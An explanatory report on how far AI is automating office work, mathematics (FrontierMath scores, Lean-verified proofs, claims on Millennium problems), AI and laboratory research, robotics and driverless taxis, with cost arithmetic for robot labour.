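Exposure scores assume that AI has the information and access it needs. In many offices, providing these is the main difficulty. An insurer may keep policies in a program from the 1980s, payments in another and correspondence in a third, with no automatic link between them, so a clerk copies numbers from one screen to another. She also knows things that nobody wrote down, such as that one hospital always sends its invoices twice.

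Rare errors can also cancel out the savings. Suppose a clerk costs £4 per invoice and an AI costs 20p. If the AI lets through one more £40,000 fraud in every 10,000 invoices than the clerk would, the extra loss averages £4 per invoice, more than the £3.80 saved. A pilot with a few hundred invoices would almost certainly not include such an error. To show with 95% confidence that these errors happen less than once in 10,000 cases, a company would need about 30,000 consecutive invoices without one.

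Those who expect faster change argue that AI agents remove much of the cost of connecting old systems, because they can use ordinary software through the screen, as a clerk does. Companies have used simpler programs to do this for years, but those replay a fixed series of clicks and can fail when a button moves, whereas an agent can look for the button. A custom connection that costs £50,000 adds 10p per invoice for a company that will process 500,000 invoices, but £10 per invoice for one that will process 5,000. An agent that needs no custom connection would therefore help most in small offices and with procedures too rare to have justified their own software.

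The argument about the cost of connection is strong, but agents do not yet complete such work reliably. The best system in the first *OSWorld 2.0* results fully completed only about a fifth of the tasks. An agent also needs a login, and a company that forbids one employee to both enter and pay an invoice must likewise divide those steps between separate agents. An agent can learn from past cases what clerks did with the hospital's duplicate invoices, but the records may not include the clerks' reasons. More reliable agents would make the remaining checks quicker, but the small offices with the most to gain would take years to process 30,000 invoices of their own, so they would have to rely on evidence from the agent's supplier or from other customers, whose unwritten rules may differ.

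## Mathematics and scientific inference

Most research goes through the same seven steps, and how far AI can take a project depends on how many of them can run on a computer. A mathematician can have a computer check a finished proof, sometimes within a day. A biologist testing a drug has to wait for patients to get better or worse, and an office may have to process thousands of invoices before it knows whether an AI agent is reliable.

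| Step | Mathematics | AI research | Laboratory biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Public lists of open problems help | Managers set priorities | Depends on funding, equipment and medical need |
| Reading | Papers | Papers and code | Papers, plus know-how that laboratories never wrote down |
| Forming a hypothesis | On a computer | On a computer | On a computer |
| Designing a test | State the theorem exactly | Write the experiment as a program | Plan around the equipment and samples available |
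| Running it | Search for a proof | Train and test models, for hours or weeks | Wait for cells, animals or patients |
| Interpreting | A valid proof settles the statement | Judge whether the comparison was fair | Also rule out contamination and faulty instruments |
| Convincing others | A proof checker, then readers | Reviewers and repeat experiments | Reviewers, repeat experiments, sometimes regulators |

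In mathematics a computer can carry out every step. The same is almost true of AI research, although its experiments occupy expensive chips. In a biology laboratory AI can speed up the reading and planning, but not the growth of the cells. Fields such as climate modelling and protein design fall in between, because a simulation gives a quick answer that someone must still compare with measurements. Erdil also expected AI to reach mathematics early, for evolutionary reasons.

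### Set problems and open problems

In mid-2024 AI models still performed poorly on school mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. Epoch tracks their progress with a set of hard problems, also called FrontierMath. Its top level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems whose writers know the answers but have kept most of them private. The best model solved about 5% of these problems in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved 13%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The technology outlet QbitAI reported that Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

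The first and last scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and released a corrected version in June 2026. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the new Tier 4 has 43 problems and the main score excludes two public ones, so 97.6% would mean solving 40 of the other 41. If 42% of the old Tier 4 problems were faulty and no model could solve a faulty problem, the first score of 5% would correspond to about 9% of the sound problems. The correction therefore explains little of the rise. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch used in 2025.

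Models did far worse on problems that nobody had solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. Bloom, who maintains a public database of such problems, chose the 68 from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%).

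By 29 October, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI, which used a model unavailable to the public. The list does not show how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from spending more on each problem.

The cost can be low when a model succeeds. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding ten results it released in August took about $2,000 of computing in total, or about $200 each. That is far less than a mathematician's salary for the months such a problem might take. The estimate excludes failed attempts on other problems.

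### What a proof checker guarantees

Most of these results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or a model writes every definition and step as code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones and a few basic axioms. Because the kernel rejects flawed arguments, a model can produce thousands of them without wasting a mathematician's time.

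Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement it is given, so someone has to confirm that this statement matches the intended problem. Small slips can change its meaning. For example, Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, treats any number divided by zero as zero, so a conjecture that doesn't exclude zero as a divisor may be easy to prove, or false, only because of that convention.

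In November 2026 Lean's users had to certify a proof 17 million lines long. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the four conditions they applied:

- experts agree that the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by it;
- the code compiles without errors;
- the code proves that statement, and not a similar one;
- the proof passes the checkers.

They ran several checkers, written in different programming languages, because a single one can be wrong. A false proof would have to exploit a flaw in every checker to pass. Two months earlier, the security firm Trail of Bits had found a bug that let Lean accept a short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, as the firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains.

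Verifying a proof in Lean does not verify the paper published alongside it. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations with the Lean code and found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who reads the paper to understand the verified proof may therefore be studying a different argument.

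Lean also does not establish that a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom replied that the model had found published solutions he had not known about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it is part of the reading step.

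### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised fourteen others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the error in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that outside experts found it. At the end of November Infobae still reported three withdrawals.

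The three withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4% of the 722, but they include only those in which someone has found an error that OpenAI could not repair. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Readers will take a long time to find them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts close to his own field and considered seven relevant, one of which had a Lean proof.

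The release doesn't give a success rate either. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures too. Without them, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which kinds of problem the model cannot solve.

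### The famous problems

Several claims concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. By late November, the standing of these claims varied a good deal.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that, under these equations, a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. In the proof, an outside force pushes the fluid, which the prize rules allow, and the Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled". In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge claimed the stronger result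 that this can happen without an outside force. They had not released a file of numerical data that their proof depends on, so others could not fully check it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof that he had found with the company's model Claude, and the Lean community certified it the next day. The Clay Institute's continued listing of the problem as unsolved is not evidence against the proof. As unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes, the problem was still listed that way on 22 November because the institute's rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance.

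A third claim is that OpenAI has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. Five physicists examined the proof and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, though they do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Peter Woit of Columbia University replies in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official statement of the prize problem explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence proof. If he is right, the first half of the problem remains open even if the code has no errors.

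OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any algorithm must be on certain logic problems. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper but still refutes the hypothesis. Two of the computer scientists who formulated the hypothesis are helping to organise a review, which was still under way in early November.

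Forecasters had expected slower progress. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The same article reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated about an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis coming in 2050.

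### What mathematicians still do

Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler version that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including some that Alpöge cannot yet explain. James Maynard of Oxford put the chance that the proof is correct at 98% or 99%, but said mathematicians had mainly wanted to know why the hypothesis was true (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*). Other mathematicians cannot use the ideas elsewhere until someone extracts them from the code.

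AI may already choose some of the questions. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of the October problems itself, because they were too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at the company to have thought of. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

AI is also changing how known proofs are translated into Lean. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard has a five-year grant to lead the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that dozens of Claude agents finished the job in eleven days. Buzzard says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, since the theorem was already proved. It does show that AI can take over skilled work that had been funded as years of human effort.

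Routine use of AI in mathematics is growing quickly. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Some of the increase may reflect greater openness about using AI.

### How much AI research AI does

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

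OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a threshold rather than a share. The company said it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. If that proportion still held when the agents later reached a 35% success rate on such tasks, they completed fewer than 18% of them unaided.

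Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

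Two papers are a very small sample. Authors may favour their own way of answering a question, but they are also best placed to notice a poor experiment. The validity of a Lean proof doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, whereas a machine learning experiment can run without errors and still compare the wrong things. AI therefore seems to have advanced much further in running such experiments than in designing and interpreting them.

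### Whether AI research comes before other work

Some researchers expect AI to automate AI research well before most other jobs. The work happens on computers, AI companies understand it better than any other kind of work, and each improvement yields a better model for doing further research. On this view, the wider economy would change little at first, then quickly once much more capable systems arrived.

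In an essay for Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that research and development accounts for less of economic growth than people assume, and that investment and all other work also contribute. They also think research jobs need such a wide range of abilities that an AI able to do them entirely could do most other jobs too. Companies would then earn more by selling AI for ordinary work than by keeping it for research.

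Much depends on whether extra thinking can make up for scarce experiments. Suppose research output is

Y = 2 / (1/L + 1/C),

where L is research labour, C is computing for experiments, and both start at 1. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If AI multiplies research labour by ten and computing stays fixed, output rises only 1.8 times, and no amount of extra labour can more than double it. With an elasticity above 1 there would be no such ceiling. Nobody has measured the figure well enough to settle the matter, and clever researchers may find ways to learn more from smaller experiments.

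Progress in mathematics weakens one of Erdil and Barnett's arguments. Models proved famous theorems while still failing at many ordinary office tasks, so a system can evidently excel at one kind of research without the abilities most jobs require. But AI research has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed at the kind of judgement that a proof checker makes less necessary. Even if AI research is automated first, Erdil and Barnett's main claim could still hold, because it concerns where most of the economic value would come from.

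### Laboratory science

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Further experiments on the enzymes can't settle the dispute over who contributed the idea. One test would be whether a model without access to the group's findings could reach the same hypothesis from published data.

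Automated laboratories take over some of the physical work of experiments. In 2023 Szymanski and colleagues described one at Berkeley in which robots mixed and heated powders, and software interpreted the X-ray patterns of the products. They reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials, partly because the software had misinterpreted the patterns.

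A later project had a goal that was easier to measure. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed about 36,000 reactions for an automated laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. The laboratory could run many reactions at once and score each by how much protein it produced, so the project had most of the properties that Wei associates with easy training. Few questions in biology can be scored as quickly and unambiguously.

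Most laboratories still rely on people's hands. In mid-2025 Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks using either AI models or only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). This difference is well within chance, and too few people finished for the main outcome to reveal a moderate benefit. When the individual tasks were combined, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial shows that chatbots of that time did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it provides little evidence about stronger models or experienced scientists.

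### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal return. An air force that is short of aircraft gains little from more pilots. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei applies the idea to intelligence and asks how much faster a task would go if the people or machines doing it were cleverer. He lists five things that can hold a task back:

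- the outside world has its own speed, since cells and animals take time to grow;
- the data may not exist, as when physicists need a larger particle accelerator;
- some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very capable mind could predict them only slightly better;
- laws, habits and people's consent limit what anyone may do;
- physical laws set some limits that nobody can break.

Mathematics faces few of these obstacles, so its returns to intelligence should be unusually high. Amodei expects high returns in biology too, because intelligence can be used to get around every limit except the last. Better experiments on cells could replace some tests on animals, for instance. He predicts that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

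Drug development is a good test because it faces most of these limits. Suppose a drug takes five years to discover and test in the laboratory, seven years to test in patients and one year for regulators to review. An AI that made the first stage instant would cut the total from thirteen years to eight. The later stages can be much shorter than this. Companies designed Covid-19 vaccines within weeks and regulators authorised the first within a year, but governments had paid for the trials in advance and infections were common enough to give quick results.

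Amodei argues that trials are slow partly because most drugs work only modestly. The arithmetic supports him. For a typical trial comparing two groups, the number of patients needed in each is roughly

n = 16/d²,

where d is the average benefit divided by the usual spread between patients. A drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, and one twice as effective needs about 100. AI could also pick better candidates. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so raising the success rate from 10% to 20% would halve the number of trial programmes behind each approved drug, even if no single trial became shorter.

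In an early example of a gain at the first stage, Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to design drugs, reported that it took about 18 months to go from looking for a target to choosing a candidate drug for a lung-scarring disease. The candidate was ready in 2021, and a journal published results from a trial with 71 patients in 2025. The results were promising, but a trial of that size can't establish that a drug is safe and effective enough for general use.

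Companies must still look for rare harms even if drugs improve or trials get smaller. To show with 95% confidence that a serious side effect affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, a company must treat about 3,000 people and see no cases. If the harm takes five years to appear, the company must also wait five years. An AI might eventually predict such harms from laboratory data, but regulators could rely on its predictions only after comparing many of them with patients' actual outcomes.

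## Physical work: robots and people directed by AI

An AI system can do physical work only by controlling machines, such as robots and vehicles, or by instructing people. For example, a system that can plan a new kitchen still needs a robot or a person to install the cupboards.

Software already directs some physical work. A navigation app gives any driver much of the street knowledge that London taxi drivers spend years acquiring, and warehouse workers hear through a headset which shelf to go to next. A more capable system could watch through a phone camera and talk an apprentice through a boiler repair. Directing people this way needs no new machinery, because the worker supplies the hands, balance and sense of touch. But instructions convey knowledge more easily than skill. In the laboratory trial with novices, AI advice did not make most of them competent.

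A robot also has to learn the skill, and it learns mainly from recorded examples of movement. Moravec thought evolution explained why such skills are hard for machines, but a shortage of data may also explain much of the difficulty.

### From camera image to motor command

Most general-purpose robots now use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one of these from the American company Physical Intelligence. Suppose someone tells a robot to clean the kitchen, and speech-recognition software turns the words into text. The system can then work as follows:

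1. A planning model picks the next small step, such as "open the fridge door".
2. An image generator draws what the robot's cameras should show a few seconds later. The picture can specify how to grip the handle, which the words leave out.
3. The main model takes in the text, the picture, the positions of the robot's joints and the latest images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist.
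4. A smaller network attached to the main model starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into 50 successive movement commands. On most of the company's robots, these cover one second.
5. A conventional controller drives the motors accordingly. Within half a second, the robot switches to a new set of commands based on newer images.

The main model has about 5 billion parameters, so it is small compared with chatbots. Most of it began as a Google model already trained on text and images, so it could recognise a fridge before it was trained to open one.

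### Too little data about movement

Goldberg (2025) estimated in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The figure is plausible, since Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion word fragments, or roughly 11 trillion words. Reading them at 250 words a minute without a break would take about 86,000 years.

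Robots need training data that pairs video with the motor commands that produced each movement. The largest such dataset that Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, knew of held about one year of recordings, collected in under a year. At that rate, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up with language models. If collection doubled every year, the total would reach 100,000 years of recordings in about 17 years. Robots may also need less data than language models did, since they can start from models that can already interpret instructions.

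One way to collect the data is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely and repeats a task, such as folding a towel, hundreds of times. The recordings are precise but slow to make, and many show mistakes. To make use of the poor ones, Ai and colleagues labelled recordings for speed, quality and errors, then told the trained model to work fast, at the highest quality and without mistakes. In a laundry test, adding lower-quality recordings kept improving a model trained with these labels, but could worsen a model trained without the labels.

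Simulation is much cheaper and works well for robots that walk or fly. But Goldberg calls it notoriously unreliable for handling objects, because tiny errors in simulating friction or contact can determine whether a robot holds a glass or drops it.

YouTube alone has about 35,000 years of video of people, but Goldberg did not expect software to recover precise finger movements from flat images in the foreseeable future. A more recent result suggests that data about people still helps. In September 2026 the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained the same way but without its dataset of human behaviour, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Figure built the dataset itself, so the result is weaker evidence that ordinary internet video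 would help.

Goldberg's preferred remedy is to put robots to work on narrow tasks and record what they do. He would use conventional engineering to make them reliable enough to sell, then use their data to teach them related skills. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years as its robots sorted more than 100 million packages. Physical Intelligence (2026) published a similar result from a company whose robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. Adding that company's data to the early training of the robots' AI model halved the number of times a person had to step in per load.

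In principle, deployed robots could close the gap quickly. Ten thousand of them working 20 hours a day would record more than 8,000 years of movement each year, but much of it would be repetitive. Ai and colleagues found that removing the most varied fifth of their robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth. Data from a factory robot that repeats one operation 90,000 times does little to help a household robot learn what it needs.

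### Unfamiliar homes and factory stations

Ai and colleagues tested their model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that it had not seen in training. They gave it sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying up and wiping spills, and it followed most of them. Across all their experiments, success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks, but 60% to 80% on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a different robot. For longer new tasks, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a person had to talk the robot through each step. The researchers could then train the planning model on those spoken steps, without recording any new movements.

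In another test, the model folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all its laundry training had been on other robots. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators who controlled the arms remotely and had also never used them to fold a shirt. The model therefore matched people operating an awkward machine, which is a much lower standard than matching a person folding by hand.

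These are a company's tests of its own product. Ai and colleagues admit that they can't always tell which tasks are new to the model, because their training data is so large that it may contain something similar.

Robots do better in factories, which are more orderly. Companies supplied most of the figures below, which were reported in Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) and City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. Journalists timed one robot themselves for Le Café du Geek's *On a vu un robot humanoïde travailler dans une usine automobile*. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* calculates the speed of a Figure robot at BMW from its total output.

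| Robot and task | Success rate | Time per item | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aitu: separating pieces of fabric | 97%, for one product and fabric type | Not given | Xinhua |
| G2: cutting screw threads in seat-belt parts | Not given | 12.9 seconds at best; a worker took about 18 | Xinhua |
| Kuavo: loading car parts | Above 98% | 35 to 40 seconds; a skilled worker takes about 15 | City News Service |
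| Unitree G1-D: putting plastic parts in a crate | No errors in a short visit | About 15 seconds, at least three times as long as a worker | Le Café du Geek |
| Figure 02: placing sheet metal for welding | Not given | About 50 seconds; no figure for workers | Centrum.cz |

A Kuavo robot completes nearly 100 loading cycles an hour, so even if 98% succeeded, someone would have to deal with about two failures an hour. The robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily.

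Ordinary robot arms can do such loading in as little as 10 seconds. Factories try humanoids because humanoids can be moved between tasks, and because rebuilding an old plant around fixed arms can cost more than the arms. Most factory automation so far has come from machines that do a few things very well. Five million industrial robots of all kinds were in use worldwide in 2025, according to figures quoted by Market Business News, while City News Service expects China to ship 62,500 humanoids in 2026.

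### Whether robots need touch

In September 2025 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built robot vacuum cleaners and factory robots, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that this generation of humanoids would never become dexterous. He says that before machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, engineers had converted the raw signals into forms that preserved what people need to understand them. Speech systems, for instance, built on decades of work on compressing telephone calls. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record, store and replay touch, and companies such as Tesla and Figure were planning to train their robots mainly on video.

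Brooks cites an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, and people also sense force through their muscles and tendons. Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

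Three months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) presented evidence against part of this argument, although it was a response to Benjie Holson, not Brooks. Holson, a colleague of Brooks whose criticisms of robot training Brooks quotes, had proposed 15 household challenges for humanoids. The paper reports that robots with simple two-fingered grippers used a key, spread peanut butter and washed a greasy pan. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data, and the average success rate was 52%. A model without the company's earlier robot training never succeeded.

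The robots had no force sensors, which Holson had thought several of the tasks would require. He said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. A wrist camera can show how far a knife bends or bread squashes, which gives a rough measure of force.

These results refute the view that a robot needs touch for every delicate task, but they don't show that cameras are enough for all of them. Brooks's example is finding the right object in a bag without looking, and a wrist camera would not help much inside a dark bag. Physical Intelligence trained its robots by teleoperation, so the results don't test Brooks's objection to learning from video of people.

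The match experiment may also exaggerate the problem for a robot that has never had touch, because the woman had relied on it all her life and her difficulty was sudden. She still succeeded in the end, so touch may matter most for speed and reliability, which determine whether a robot is worth buying.

Brooks also warns that walking robots can be dangerous to people nearby. Their legs can swing violently as they try to recover their balance, and a robot twice as tall as another, with the same proportions, weighs eight times as much. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized one. Wheels avoid much of this danger, which is why Holson favours machines with arms on a wheeled base. Holson now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15. He says that what works in a demonstration may fail with a different table, different lighting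 or another sock.

### Driverless taxis

Driving is the physical job in which AI has come closest to replacing the person on the spot. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. In December 2018 it started charging passengers around Phoenix, mostly with an employee still behind the wheel, and in October 2020 it opened a service there with no one in the driver's seat. It opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. The public waited 11 to 15 years after the first road tests for a driverless ride, depending on the city. By February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

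Waymo's safety record is good so far. Kusano and colleagues, who include Waymo employees, compared the crash rate of its cars over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with that of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused suspected serious injuries or deaths. The distance is too short to draw a separate conclusion about deaths, because American drivers average only a little over one death per 100 million miles. Rare faults keep appearing as the fleet grows. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars after some drove past stopped school buses.

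People still help driverless cars remotely. In early 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 staff were on duty at any time to advise roughly 3,000 cars, or one person for about 43 cars. The staff respond to requests from the cars, for example by indicating which lane is open. This works as long as few cars need help at once. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many cars sent requests for confirmation at the same time, the requests piled up and some cars blocked junctions.

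Driverless taxis are good evidence of how long it can take to make a physical system reliable, but weak evidence about dexterity, because a driving system controls only steering, speed and a few signals, and the car should touch nothing but the road. A plumber's work is almost entirely contact with objects, which Goldberg says simulators reproduce badly.

### Jobs that need hands and jobs that need a presence

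As Erdil argued, working in person is not enough to delay automation, because many in-person jobs require little dexterity. Security guards mostly watch and report, receptionists greet visitors and direct them, and museum guides walk and talk. A camera, a screen or a simple wheeled machine could do a large part of each job. Robots' poor dexterity won't keep people in these jobs, but cost, law or a preference for dealing with a person may do so for years.

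Plumbers, hairdressers, care workers and electricians do skilled manual work in places that change from day to day. The relevant evidence for these jobs comes from the tests in unfamiliar homes, where the completion rate for tidying and bed-making was 56%, far below what a customer would accept from a tradesman. Factory packers and machine loaders fall in between, since they use their hands but repeat similar movements at a fixed station.

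Some occupations combine both kinds of work. A nurse, for example, explains treatments and inserts drips. A machine could take over part of the explaining long before it could safely insert a drip.

With good instructions from AI, a non-expert could do some of an expert's work in tasks where many people have the manual skill but few have the knowledge, such as diagnosing a faulty boiler. Instructions would help much less in surgery, because the manual skill is also rare.

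### What an hour of robot work costs

Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and works for 20,000 hours before it wears out, so the machine costs $5 an hour. One supervisor, paid $30 an hour, looks after four robots, which adds $7.50. If the robot works at half human speed, it needs two hours to do what a person does in one, and the equivalent human hour costs $25. In general,

cost = (P/T + W/n) / s,

where P is the robot's price, T its working life in hours, W the supervisor's hourly wage, n the number of robots per supervisor, and s the robot's speed relative to a person's. This leaves out electricity, repairs and any damage the robot does.

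| Change to the example | Cost of one human hour of work |
|---|---|
| None | $25.00 |
| The robot's price halves to $50,000 | $20.00 |
| Each supervisor looks after eight robots | $17.50 |
| The robot works at full human speed | $12.50 |
| The robot lasts only 5,000 hours | $55.00 |

Speed matters most because the robot and its supervisor both cost money by the hour. Doubling the speed halves the total cost, whereas a free robot would still cost $15 per human hour in supervision. At the same price and staffing, a robot working at Kuavo's speed, about 0.4 of a person's, would cost about $31 per human hour. One that took three times as long as a person would cost $37.50, and one matching the G2's best speed would cost about $9.

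Supervision comes second, and it may be easier to improve. Physical Intelligence quotes a customer as saying its robots packed online orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If each robot needs help 3.6% of the time, one person could in theory supervise 28 of them, but two or more would need help at once about a quarter of the time. With ten robots per person, that would happen about 5% of the time, and the cost in the example would fall to $16.

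The working life of 20,000 hours is the least certain figure. It equals about ten years of single shifts, or under three years at 20 hours a day, while the BMW pilot lasted about 1,250 hours. The price in the example is at the low end for factories. A consultancy study quoted by Centrum.cz puts a complete humanoid system at 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech crowns, roughly $100,000 to $230,000. The robot maker 1X advertises a humanoid for homes at $20,000, but that price would cut the cost in the example only from $25 to $17, because supervision and speed would stay the same.

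Whether a robot is cheaper than a worker also depends on wages. If both the worker and the supervisor earned $5 an hour, the robot in the example would cost $12.50 per human hour, so the worker would be cheaper. Aitu estimates that its garment robot could pay for itself in about 18 months. To do so in a low-wage factory, it would have to be cheaper, faster or less closely supervised than the robot in the example. Centrum.cz found that nobody had yet published proof of such a return on a factory line.

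Without a supervisor's wage, the example household robot would cost $10 per human hour. But if it completed only 56% of its tasks, it would meet the replacement condition only where human work cost more than about $18 an hour, even if checking its work cost nothing and its failures caused no damage.

### People directed by AI, then robots building robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an essay by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, puts the two routes in sequence. It assumes that AI can already do essentially all cognitive labour. AI systems first direct human workers, which Hadshar and Davidson think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots and factories, and the number of robots at first doubles about once a year. Later, microscopic machines would copy themselves within days or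 weeks.

In the first stage, AI could raise each worker's output through better designs, schedules and instructions, and people who had lost office jobs could move to factories and building sites. Neither requires dexterous robots. But a tenfold rise in total output would be hard to achieve this way. About 15% of American workers are now in farming, mining, construction and manufacturing. If that share tripled, each worker would still have to produce more than three times as much as now, with fewer machines per person until factories had built more.

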